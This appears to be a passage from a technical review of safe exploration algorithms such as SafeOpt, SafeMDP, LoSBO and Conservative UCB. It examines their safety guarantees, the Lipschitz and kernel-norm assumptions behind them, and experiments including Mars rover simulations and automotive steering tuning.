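Applying this operator to the seed set repeatedly until it adds no new points gives the safely reachable set R̄_ε(S₀). In the example, this set extends to x = 2.1 for ε = 0.2 and to x = 2.3 for ε = 0. The highest value of f in the set is 1.2, at the seed x = 0. An agent that returns to the seed after exploring therefore meets the guarantee, although f reaches 3 outside the set.

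The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every option that SafeOpt tries is safe, and after t* rounds the option with the highest lower bound is within ε of the best value in R̄_ε(S₀). The number t* is the smallest t for which

t / (βₜγₜ) ≥ C₁(|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε², with βₜ = 2B + 300γₜ log³(t/δ).

Here |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of options the agent could reach with exact measurements. B limits the complexity of f as measured by the kernel, γₜ is the most information t measurements could provide about f, and C₁ depends only on the noise. Halving ε quadruples the right-hand side, just as halving the margin quadrupled the measurements needed in the example. A rougher function has a larger γₜ, which also increases the number of rounds.

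The constants are too large for practical use. With B = 1, γₜ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a βₜ of about 131,700 in round 100, so the interval extends 363 standard deviations to each side. An agent using intervals this wide would certify almost nothing as safe. Experimenters use much smaller values, so their results show how safe those values are in practice but do not test the theorem.

Sui and colleagues also compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, an optimistic algorithm without a safety rule, on film ratings and on data from 351 spinal stimulations of injured rats. In the film test, the agent had to avoid recommending films the user had rated below the average of all ratings. For one user, the agent started from *Return of the Jedi*, and SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all above the threshold, while GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. Over 300 rounds,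 SafeOpt made unsafe choices in both applications, but very rarely.

The agent can also certify an option x′ without the Lipschitz rule if the Gaussian process's lower bound at x′ is at least h. Sui and colleagues prove a version of their theorem that allows both rules, but its sample bound is worse because it depends on the number of all options in D rather than the number of reachable ones. They add that in practice the agent can use the Gaussian process alone, so it doesn't need to know L. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) notes that an approach that avoids the Lipschitz constant gives up the guarantee on exploration. That paper keeps the reachability operator and, like SafeOpt, guarantees only the best reachable option.

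### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can jump from any certified option to any other, which suits an engineer choosing settings for a machine. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) mentions that SafeOpt had already helped tune a quadrotor's controller. A rover, however, has to drive through the places in between, and it may reach a safe spot that it cannot leave.

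Their algorithm, SafeMDP, extends SafeOpt to this case. The agent knows where each action leads, and no action has a random outcome. It does not know which states are safe. A state s is safe if an unknown function r(s) is at least h, and the agent can measure r, with some noise, in the states it visits. To enlarge a safe set S, it accepts a new state only if the state meets three conditions:

- The Lipschitz rule certifies the state as safe.
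- The agent can reach the state from S with a single action.
- The agent can get back from the state to S by a route that uses only certified states.

Suppose the agent can move freely between rooms A and B. One-way doors lead from B to C, from C to D and from D back to A. The agent stays out of C even after certifying it, because the only way out leads through D, which it has not yet certified. Once it certifies D, the agent has a safe way back from C, so C joins the safe set. D joins in the next round, because the agent can now reach it from C.

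In SafeMDP, as in SafeOpt, the agent picks the most uncertain expander, but it then has to travel there along the shortest safe path. The sample bound is nearly the same. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and after a finite number of measurements its safe set contains everything that is safely reachable at accuracy ε. SafeMDP aims to map the safely reachable area completely and does not try to maximise a reward.

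Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of an area of Mars, 120 metres by 70. A simulated rover moved between one-metre squares and could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, with a cautious safety threshold of 25 degrees. Safety depended on the direction of travel, because the rover could drive down slopes that it could not climb, which made a crater in one corner a trap. Each method ran for 525 rounds or until it attempted an unsafe move.

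| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area |
| SafeMDP without expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| Safety check without return check | Soon had no safe path to its next target |
| No safety check | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

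The comparison supports both checks, since removing either one led to failure. It is weaker evidence for the theorem. Turchetta and colleagues fixed βₜ at 2, which gives intervals of about 1.4 standard deviations either side, and the rover certified moves directly from the Gaussian process instead of using the Lipschitz rule. They also had to tune the model to the one-metre grid. If the model is too conservative for the spacing between squares, the agent cannot certify even the next square.

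Gaussian processes also become slow as data accumulate. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ, so the time to add a measurement stays constant. The agent also knows where its actions lead, and it needs a known Lipschitz constant. In tests on artificial grids and Martian terrain data, it found nearly three times as many safe states as an agent with a Gaussian process and never violated the safety limit.

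However, since f can change by Lλ over the distance λ, the confidence interval always extends at least Lλ to each side of the average, no matter how many measurements the agent takes. With L = 1 and λ = 0.2, the agent in the line example could never get past x = 2.1. A smaller λ would reduce this error but leave fewer measurements to average.

### When moves involve chance

SafeMDP can judge states individually because its agent knows exactly where each action leads. Moldovan and Abbeel had already shown that no list of safe states is enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a move has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the agent. If their criterion requires a chance of return δ of 0.8, a policy may include this move at most 22 times, because 0.99²² is just over 0.80 and 0.99²³ is below it. Whether the move is acceptable depends on the rest of the policy, so the criterion has to apply to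 whole policies.

They also reject two other definitions that look reasonable. One requires only that a way home exist in every world the agent considers possible. This definition is met even if the way home is up in one world and left in another, and a wrong turn cannot be undone. An agent that does not know which world it is in would then have only an even chance of getting home.

The other definition averages over the possible worlds. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, every push opens the gate with probability 1/2, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get home eventually. In reality, there is a 1/2 chance that the gate is locked and the agent never gets home.

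Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists under the correct definition is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. They instead use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Their agent plans with the averaged model but subtracts a penalty for each action whose outcome it is unsure about. If the agent assigns probability p to a move always working and 1 − p to it never working, the penalty is 2p(1 − p).

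For the gate, p is 1/2 and the penalty is 1/2 per push. The penalty lowers the estimated chance of getting home from 1 to 0, which is overcautious because the true chance is 1/2. Moldovan and Abbeel found that half the penalty would have been enough in their experiments. For the gate, half the penalty makes the estimate exactly 1/2, which is the true chance.

At every step, the agent computes the best way home from each state. It then looks for the most informative policy whose estimated chance of getting home, after penalties, is at least δ. It takes one action, updates its beliefs and plans again. New observations can make a forbidden move permissible. In one small grid world, the agent at first avoided a move because it knew of no way back, then made it after seeing more of the map.

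Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover exploring a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. This rover could measure heights from a distance, though less precisely the further away they were, so it could learn about a slope without driving onto it. They scored the rover by how much it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

| Required chance of return (δ) | Reduction in uncertainty |
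|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Where there are traps, some caution therefore helps an agent learn more, since a trapped agent can't explore any further. But safety and learning did conflict among the cautious rovers. The one with δ = 0.70 learned almost five times as much as the one with δ = 0.98, but had a much higher risk of never getting home. The results come from a single area, so the exact ratios may not carry over to other terrain.

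*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the SafeMDP approach to actions with random outcomes, such as a rover skidding on sand or ice. The method requires that a state be safe in itself, that the agent have a guaranteed way back from it through safe states, and that the agent be able to reach it without risking a skid into a state that fails either of the first two tests. The agent learns which states are dangerous, but it must know the probability of each outcome in advance.

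### How far the safe region can grow

In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) study the opposite case, an agent that knows which states violate the safety limit but not exactly where its actions lead. It starts with an uncertain model, which lists the possible next states for each state-action pair. The list must include the true next state.

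A feasible zone is a set of such pairs that the agent can use forever without violating the limit. Every state in the zone must satisfy the limit, and every next state on a pair's list must have at least one action in the zone. The agent need not be able to return to its starting point, because Yang and colleagues assume that it can begin a run in any state. A place where it would circle safely forever is therefore acceptable.

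A more precise model has shorter lists, so more pairs qualify for the zone. A larger zone lets the agent try more pairs, which makes the model more precise. The algorithm, called safe equilibrium exploration, therefore alternates between computing the zone and updating the model. It computes the largest feasible zone under the current model, and the agent tries every pair in it. The algorithm then removes all possibilities that conflict with the results or with the Lipschitz constant.

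Suppose each state is a single number, L is 1, and the current zone covers the states from 0 to 6. The agent has tried one pair that leads to state 5. An untried pair at a distance of 2 from that pair must lead to a state between 3 and 7. Because 7 lies outside the zone, the agent cannot use the untried pair yet. Later the zone grows to include a pair that is 0.5 away from the untried pair and leads to state 5.2. The untried pair must now lead to a state between 4.7 and 5.7, so it can join the zone.

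Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less precise. With finitely many states and actions, the process ends after finitely many rounds. It ends at an equilibrium, where the agent has learned everything it can inside the zone, but not enough to enlarge it. This final zone can be smaller than the one an agent with a perfect model would have. If the largest zone consists of separate regions, exploration will probably cover only the region where it began, as with the gap on the line. To explore another region, the agent would have to start there.

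They also prove that a zone can grow beyond the largest one for the current model only if data from inside the zone rule out some outcome outside it. They conclude that safe exploration requires some form of continuity. The proof is convincing, but the conclusion is slightly too strong. An agent that knows a cart's equations of motion but not its mass could work out the mass from safe trials, then use the equations to predict the outcomes of untried actions. The agent needs some known connection between the inside and the outside of the zone, and a Lipschitz constant is one very general kind.

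The equilibrium is also hard to compute. Finding every outcome that conflicts with the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so the practical version only checks outcomes against the lists of other pairs, one pair at a time. This check may leave some impossible outcomes in the model, which makes the zone smaller than necessary but not less safe.

Yang and colleagues tested this version on three simulated control tasks, with no violations. For a unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle, the final zone covered 95.78 per cent of what a perfect model would allow, but for a pendulum it covered only about 52 per cent. Yang and colleagues do not determine how much of this shortfall comes from the equilibrium and how much from the approximation.

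The remaining task was a double integrator, which works like a cart whose speed the agent can change a little at each step. The agent had to keep the cart's position and speed within fixed limits. At the start, it knew the exact effects of its actions only in a small region around the resting position. When this region had a radius of 2 for states and 1 for actions, the agent eventually found the whole zone, but when both radii were 1, it found 0.44 per cent of it.

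The choice of L mattered just as much. The task's true Lipschitz constant is 1.73, and any higher value is also a valid bound.

| Value of L given to the agent | Rounds until the zone stopped growing | Share of the largest possible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Overestimating L by 10 per cent did little harm, but overestimating it by 16 per cent ended exploration almost immediately. The drop is probably so sudden because positions and speeds are whole numbers in this task. When L reaches 2, the results for two neighbouring pairs can be two grid squares apart, which adds several possible outcomes to each list at once. Setting L too high keeps the agent safe but can prevent it from learning much.

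## What if the smoothness assumptions are wrong?

The agent stays safe if the Lipschitz constant is set too high, but not necessarily if it is set too low. In the example on a line, the true constant is 1 and f is negative between x = 2.3 and x = 3.0. Suppose the designer sets L = 0.5. The agent then uses the lower bound of 0.8 at x = 1.0 to certify as safe every point up to 1.0 + 0.8/0.5 = 2.6, where f is about −0.3. The agent gets no warning, because f fell by only 0.2 between its first two measurements, which is consistent with L = 0.5.

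If the designer sets L = 2 instead, each certified step is half as long. The first measurement certifies points up to x = 0.5 rather than 1.0. If f is linear between measurements, three measurements take the agent to about x = 1.36, compared with 2.1 for L = 1. With closely spaced options, the agent would still get close to 2.1 eventually. But if the options were 0.6 apart, the first step would not reach the next option, so exploration would never start.

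Even with the right L, the agent can certify unsafe points if the confidence interval is too narrow, because certification also depends on the interval's lower bound. This matters most for the version of SafeOpt that doesn't use a Lipschitz constant, which is popular in robotics.

### What the scaling factor must contain

SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimisation, meaning that it uses a statistical model to choose each trial. Its interval for each option is the estimate plus or minus β standard deviations. Sui and colleagues wrote this factor as √βₜ, but later papers write β. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined what β must be for the safety guarantee to hold in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*.

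The most common formula in the theory comes from a 2017 paper by Chowdhury and Gopalan:

βₜ = B + R√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

As in SafeOpt's original formula, B is an upper bound on the norm of f (a measure of its complexity), γ measures the information gained, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. R describes the noise. When B, R and γ are all 1 and δ is 0.05, β is about 4.2. SafeOpt's original formula gave 363 for similar values, so newer theory has largely solved the problem of huge constants.

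The remaining problem is B. Since β can never be smaller than B, a function with a norm of 10 needs an interval of at least 10 standard deviations on each side. Implementations have used fixed values of β such as 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation that used a theoretically valid β, and without a valid β the safety theorem doesn't apply. Engineers can often find a working value by trial and error, but SafeOpt is meant for problems where even the first few trials must be safe.

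### How often the shortcut fails

Fiedler and colleagues first tested whether intervals with β = 2 contain the true function. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy measurements from each. On average, a function fell outside its interval at one or more inputs in 2,727 of its 10,000 datasets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882. This suggests that β = 2 almost always works for some functions and usually fails for others, and a designer who doesn't know the function can't tell which kind it is.

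A function can leave its interval without causing an unsafe trial, because the agent may never try the inputs where that happens. To measure actual violations, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, for 20 rounds per run. They compared the shortcut with Real-β-SafeOpt, which is SafeOpt with a valid β. It replaces γ with a quantity computed from the inputs the agent has measured, but it still needs B. The table also includes their own algorithm, LoSBO, which does not need B for safety.

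| Algorithm | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
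| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

Performance is how far the value of the agent's chosen option is above the safety threshold, divided by the distance from the threshold to the function's maximum.

The average violation rate for B = 2.5 was below the 1 per cent limit set by δ, but an engineer usually has only one function to optimise, and for the worst function the rate was 13 times the limit. With the correct norm there were no violations in a million runs, so the valid intervals were probably much wider than these functions required. That extra width hinders exploration. Almost a third of the runs never started exploring, and doubling B raised that share to more than two thirds.

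The kernel can also be wrong. Its length scale determines how far the information from a measurement extends. When Fiedler and colleagues set it four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt violated the safety limit even with the correct norm. The violation rate is unclear because they report violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs but only 9.43 per cent for the worst function, and an average can't exceed the maximum.

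Adjusting the kernel to the data during the run is standard in ordinary Bayesian optimisation, but it is risky here. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies of controller tuning in which it led to safety violations. Another approach shortens the length scale on a fixed schedule, so that the model eventually becomes flexible enough for the true function. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) notes that this schedule ignores the data and explores too much. The schedule also does not guarantee safety before the model is flexible enough. Many researchers therefore fix the kernel in advance, but according to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), it is not always clear how to do this for a truly unknown function.

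### Why the norm is hard to know

A function's norm depends on its shape everywhere, including places the agent has never visited. Suppose the kernel is a bump of height 1 and f is a sum of such bumps, each multiplied by 2. The norm of f is 2 if it has a single bump, but √(25 × 2²) = 10 if it has 25 bumps that are far apart, although its highest value is still 2. An engineer therefore can't work out the norm from the highest possible value alone.

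Measurements do not solve this problem. An agent that has explored only four of the 25 bumps has evidence for a norm of √(4 × 2²) = 4. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) states that, in general, finite data only give an underestimate of the norm. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions for which the kernel defines a norm.) The problem is worse for a safe agent because it measures only inside its safe set, and the function may be roughest outside that set.

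Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm. Some give a good intuition, for example that the norm penalises rapid oscillation, but the reviewers found no realistic case in which anyone had used them to turn engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound. Choosing a very high B to be safe can stop exploration, and without a way to estimate the norm, nobody knows which values are high enough.

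### Safety from a Lipschitz constant alone

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, removes the Gaussian process from the safety check. The designer supplies a Lipschitz constant L and a bound E on the size of the measurement noise. After measuring a value y at x, the agent certifies every option x′ for which

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

This is SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule with y − E as the lower bound, which is valid because the noise is at most E. If the Lipschitz and noise assumptions both hold, every trial is certain to be safe, whereas SafeOpt guarantees safety only with high probability.

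The Gaussian process still determines which certified option the agent tries next. A bad kernel or a small β can now make exploration inefficient, but not unsafe. LoSBO used β = 2 in the tests above, the same value that caused violations in SafeOpt. However, SafeOpt's proof that the agent will find the best reachable option no longer applies. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores poorly in some unusual cases, though they did not come across any.

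A Lipschitz constant, L, is easier to interpret than a norm because it limits a function's slope. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Estimating it from trials on the real system would be circular, since those trials would already have to be safe. In the tests of LoSBO, the researchers computed L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10 per cent, so the zero in the table depends on information that real users would not have. The comparison with Real-β-SafeOpt is still fair, because that algorithm received the same L and, in one setting, the correct norm. The journal version of *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* acknowledges that a very cautious L also inhibits exploration, and describes this as unavoidable for any numerical assumption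 made in advance.

The proof also relies on noise staying within a bound E, but normally distributed noise has no upper limit. If its standard deviation is 0.1 and the designer sets E = 0.3, about one measurement in 740 is too high by more than E. Over 1,000 measurements, there is a 74 per cent chance of at least one such error. The proof then no longer rules out an unsafe trial, although the error doesn't necessarily cause one.

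Menn and colleagues extended LoSBO to several safety limits and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path and, after a simulated disturbance, turn no faster than 0.2 radians per second. In the first experiment, the algorithm tuned one setting over 15 trials and improved performance by 70 per cent. In the second, it tuned three settings over 13 trials and improved performance by about 28 per cent over that run's starting point. The car never violated either limit.

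The safety proof covers the car only if the Lipschitz constants are right, and the researchers chose these using expert knowledge and simulations. For the distance from the path, they used 4 in the first experiment and 10 in the second, with each setting scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the car strays by at most 0.5 metres in a trial, which leaves 1.5 metres of slack. With a noise bound of 0.1, the method can certify changes of up to 0.35 in a setting if the constant is 4, but only 0.14 if it is 10. For the turning rate, they used 1.5 on the car, half the value in their simulations.

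The experiment is also weak evidence that LoSBO is safer than SafeOpt in practice. A version of SafeOpt that handles several limits had no violations in simulation either, in 100 runs on each of three problems. During the tests on the car, a communication fault sent the algorithm some false measurements. Menn and colleagues take the good outcome as a sign of robustness, but the proof does not cover errors larger than the noise bound.

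### Estimating the norm from data

Some researchers try to estimate the norm instead of avoiding it. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far but differ elsewhere, and compute the norm of each. Their algorithm discards the roughly 8 per cent with the highest norms and uses the highest remaining norm as B, unless a neural network's estimate or the previous value of B is higher. As measurements accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the estimate tightens.

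This method assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the random functions' norms, instead of assuming that the norm is known. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior on the true function. If the real system has a sharp drop of a kind that the random functions rarely contain, B can still be too low.

In a test with 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for only two, well below the 10 per cent that the settings allowed. But the test functions were random sums of kernel bumps, much like the functions behind the estimate, so the test provides little evidence about systems that violate the assumption. With these settings, the theorem's guarantee is also weaker than SafeOpt's. It combines a 90 per cent probability that B is high enough with a 99 per cent probability that the intervals then hold, so it guarantees that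 all trials are safe with a probability of only about 89 per cent.

On a function with a norm of 5, the new algorithm found the optimum without a safety violation. SafeOpt stayed safe when its assumed bound on the norm was too high (B = 25), but it did not find the optimum in time. When the bound was too low (B = 1), it made unsafe trials.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method that needs neither a norm nor a Lipschitz constant. It again generates random functions that fit the data, but uses their lowest and highest values at each option directly as the confidence bounds. The method can handle functions with sudden jumps, which no Lipschitz constant can describe. For 100 options, one reward and one safety limit, the paper's theorem requires about 4,500 random functions to give 99 per cent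 confidence that the bounds have a 90 per cent probability of holding in a given round.

This method assumes that the designer can sample functions from the same distribution the true function came from. Jumps are therefore no problem if the designer's model includes them, but if it contains only smooth functions, the bounds will miss a jump, and sampling more functions from that model does not help.

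*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* instead estimates the norm from how quickly an approximation's error shrinks as the number of samples grows. No finite set of samples can rule out a narrow bump between them, so the estimate is only reliable if the observed trend continues.

Other recent work focuses on the noise. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives tight bounds that hold with certainty when the noise is bounded. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) covers noise that is not normally distributed. In a simulated control task with a safety limit, its bounds led to a higher success rate than two earlier bounds when data were plentiful. Tighter bounds reduce unnecessary caution, but bounds based on the norm still require a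 value for the norm.

### More than three dimensions

Even with the right constants, SafeOpt becomes impractical when a system has many settings, because it has to check every option on a grid. With 50 values per setting, the grid has 2,500 options for two settings and about 16 billion for six. A coarser grid may leave gaps too wide for the agent to certify any new options. In the 2025 tests by Tokmak and colleagues, SafeOpt barely explored when adjusting six or eight settings of simulated walking robots, even with a norm set low enough to encourage exploration.

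Their own algorithm places small cubes around the options it has already tried and gives each cube its own fine grid and its own norm. A local norm can be much lower than the norm of the whole function. For example, a tiny change in a setting can greatly change performance near the point where a controller becomes unstable, which raises the overall norm even if the agent never goes there. With the cubes, the algorithm improved both walking robots without a violation. The guarantee then requires the assumption about random functions to hold in every cube.

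In *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019), Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues avoid the large grid by searching along one line at a time. Each line passes through the best option found so far, and SafeOpt searches that line before the algorithm picks a new direction. They used the method to tune up to 40 settings on SwissFEL, a large X-ray laser in Switzerland, subject to a limit on electron losses. The method still assumes a bounded norm.

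Searching along lines takes little computation per round but can require many rounds. Kirschner and colleagues prove that, with random directions and no safety limit, the remaining error after K lines is at most of order (1/K)^(2/(d − 1)), plus the error of the search along each line, where d is the number of independent directions in which the function actually varies. Halving the first term takes twice as many lines for d = 3, but 32 times as many for d = 11. Progress is much faster near an optimum, where the function is usually shaped like a simple bowl.

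Fiedler and colleagues also developed LoS-GP-UCB, a version of LoSBO without a grid. Each measurement in LoSBO certifies as safe a ball of options of radius (y − E − h)/L around it. LoS-GP-UCB searches each ball separately for the option with the highest upper confidence bound, then tries the best one it finds. This is essentially the SAFE-UCB rule, which sometimes got stuck in the tests by Sui and colleagues. On 100 one-dimensional functions, however, LoS-GP-UCB did only slightly worse than LoSBO and better than Real-β-SafeOpt.

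Fiedler and colleagues then tested it on standard problems with two, six and ten dimensions, for 100 rounds each. They describe its performance as excellent and report that it stayed safe, but they compared it only with random search and again computed L from the true function. An error in L matters more in higher dimensions. Doubling L halves the radius of each ball, which reduces its volume to a quarter in two dimensions, a 64th in six and about a thousandth in ten.

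## How much performance does safety during learning cost?

An agent that starts with a strictly safe policy can usually stay safe without changing the rate at which its regret grows, but its regret is larger when that policy has a smaller safety margin. The theorems for SafeOpt and similar algorithms do not bound how much reward the agent loses before it finds the best safely reachable option. Research on constrained bandits and constrained MDPs measures that loss.

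### What counts as a violation

In a constrained MDP (CMDP), each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay within a limit. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and the agent runs 100 episodes, half with a policy whose expected cost is 0.4 and half with a policy whose expected cost is zero. If episodes under the limit can offset episodes over it, the total violation is zero, because there are 50 of each and they all differ from the limit by 0.2. If only the episodes over the limit count, the total violation is 10. If the agent must respect the limit in every episode, it fails the first time it runs the higher-cost policy.

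Cancelling makes sense for money or fuel, where a saving in one episode can offset an excess in another, but little sense for physical harm. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives two examples. In a power grid, mechanical or thermal stress builds up with repeated excesses, so the relevant measure is the total without cancelling. In automated anaesthesia, a few severe excesses can do irreversible harm, so even a small total may be too much, and the limit has to hold every time.

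Cancelling can also distort regret, because an unsafe policy may earn more reward than the best safe one and so offset losses in other episodes. Zuo and colleagues therefore use strong regret, which counts only the episodes in which the agent earns less than the best safe policy.

A limit on a whole episode can permit one dangerous step among many harmless ones. Step-wise limits prevent this by applying to each decision separately.

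Even the strictest of these guarantees usually limits expected cost. If a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, a limit of 0.2 permits a 20 per cent chance of crashing in each episode, so an agent could crash about 200 times in 1,000 episodes with zero constraint violation. The theorems also hold only with high probability, and they assume that a new episode can begin after each crash. For a machine that cannot survive a crash, the designer would have to set the limit close to zero, which makes exploration much slower.

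### Saving up for exploration

Where gains can offset losses, an agent can build up reward to cover possible losses from risky trials. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants to test new content for its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its current revenue at any point. The current content is the default arm of a bandit. After every round, the agent's total expected reward must be at least 90 per cent of what the default arm would have earned by then.

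Suppose the default arm yields a reward of 0.50 per round and the agent needs 0.45 per round to meet its target. Each pull of the default arm then adds 0.05 to the agent's budget. An unknown arm might yield nothing, so pulling it could use up 0.45, and the agent can try one after nine pulls of the default arm. Once the agent knows that an arm yields at least 0.30, pulling it uses up at most 0.15, which three default pulls cover. Pulling an arm that is certain to yield more than 0.45 adds to the budget.

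In each round, Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, optimistically selects an arm as ordinary UCB does, then uses lower confidence bounds to estimate pessimistically what the budget would be after pulling that arm. If the estimate is not negative, it pulls the arm. Otherwise, it pulls the default arm.

A simpler algorithm, BudgetFirst, builds up its entire budget before it explores. If UCB could lose up to 1,000 units of reward over the planned run, BudgetFirst needs 1,000/0.05 = 20,000 default pulls. If the best arm yields 0.70 per pull, those default pulls alone lose 4,000 units. Conservative UCB instead explores as it builds up budget. If it has to count 100 exploratory pulls as yielding no reward, it needs 900 default pulls to offset them, which lose 180 units.

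BudgetFirst thus multiplies the regret, while Conservative UCB adds a separate term to it. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the added term in the worst case. Their lower bound holds even if the agent only has to meet the target at the end of the run, so having to meet it throughout does not worsen the best possible worst-case guarantee.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to rewards that depend linearly on the features of each action. The added term does not grow with time in this setting, so the overall rate is still about √T. The term is larger when the target is stricter and smaller when the default policy is already close to optimal. The rate is the same even if the agent doesn't initially know the default policy's reward.

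### Safety in every round

In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2020) require the expected reward to stay above a threshold in every round, because a patient in a clinical trial gains nothing from another patient's recovery, whereas a company can make up for a bad day with a good one. In the paper's clinical example, an action is a mixture of treatments, and its expected reward is a sum of the treatment amounts, weighted by values the agent does not know.

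The algorithm, SEGE (Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation), starts from a baseline action whose expected reward is known to be at least b₀. The threshold b must be lower than b₀, and the agent may risk the difference, b₀ − b, in each round. It explores by blending a safe action with a random one.

In Khezeli and Bitar's simulation, b₀ is 2.24 and b is 80 per cent of that, or about 1.79, so the agent may risk losing 0.448 of the reward. Actions are at most 2 units apart and the reward changes by at most 1 per unit, so a random action can be at most 2 worse than the safe one. A blend of 22.4 per cent random action and 77.6 per cent safe action therefore lowers the reward by at most 0.448, whatever the weights are. This makes the blend safe to use from the first round.

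As its estimates improve, the agent finds safe actions that are better than the baseline and explores around those. It plays the action that looks best only if it has collected enough information for the current round and that action's lower confidence bound is at least b. It needs about √T rounds of exploration in total, and its regret is at most of order √T log T. Existing lower bounds show that even an agent without a safety requirement must have regret of order √T in the worst case, so safety changes the rate by at most a logarithmic factor here.

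Khezeli and Bitar compared SEGE with CLUCB, the algorithm from *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, in 250 simulated runs. SEGE stayed above the threshold in every round of every run, while CLUCB fell below it early on, which its cumulative target allows. But SEGE's regret grew faster at first, so its stricter guarantee meant giving up some reward.

An agent that must stay close to a baseline in each round may rarely need to play baseline actions. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) proves that its algorithm plays them only on the order of log T times in T rounds. The algorithm adds some randomness to these actions so that the agent keeps learning when it plays them.

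### When the best action is at the limit

In SEGE, the threshold applies to the reward, so the best action always satisfies it with room to spare. Safety can also be separate from reward. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) mentions an operator who manages electricity demand to reduce costs without exceeding the grid's limits. The cheapest safe action may be one that loads a cable to its limit.

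Suppose an action is a number x between 0 and 1, larger values are better, and the load on a cable is μx, which must not exceed 0.5. The agent knows only that μ is at most 1, so it knows from the start that any x up to 0.5 is safe. If the true μ is 0.6, every x up to 0.83 is safe, but the agent has to learn this from actions it already knows to be safe.

Amani and colleagues' algorithm, Safe-LUCB, has two phases. In the pure exploration phase, the agent picks random actions from the initial safe set and uses their rewards only to learn about the unknown weights. In the second phase, it computes confidence bounds for the weights, keeps only the actions that are safe for every set of weights within the bounds, and plays the one with the highest expected reward that the bounds allow. In the cable example, an upper bound of 0.65 on μ would let the agent go up to x = 0.77.

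Its regret depends on the distance between the limit and the safety value of the best safe action, which Amani and colleagues call the safety gap. If x can be anything up to 1, the best safe action is x = 0.83, which puts the load at the limit, so the gap is zero. If the equipment cannot go above x = 0.7, the best safe action has a load of 0.42, so the gap is 0.08.

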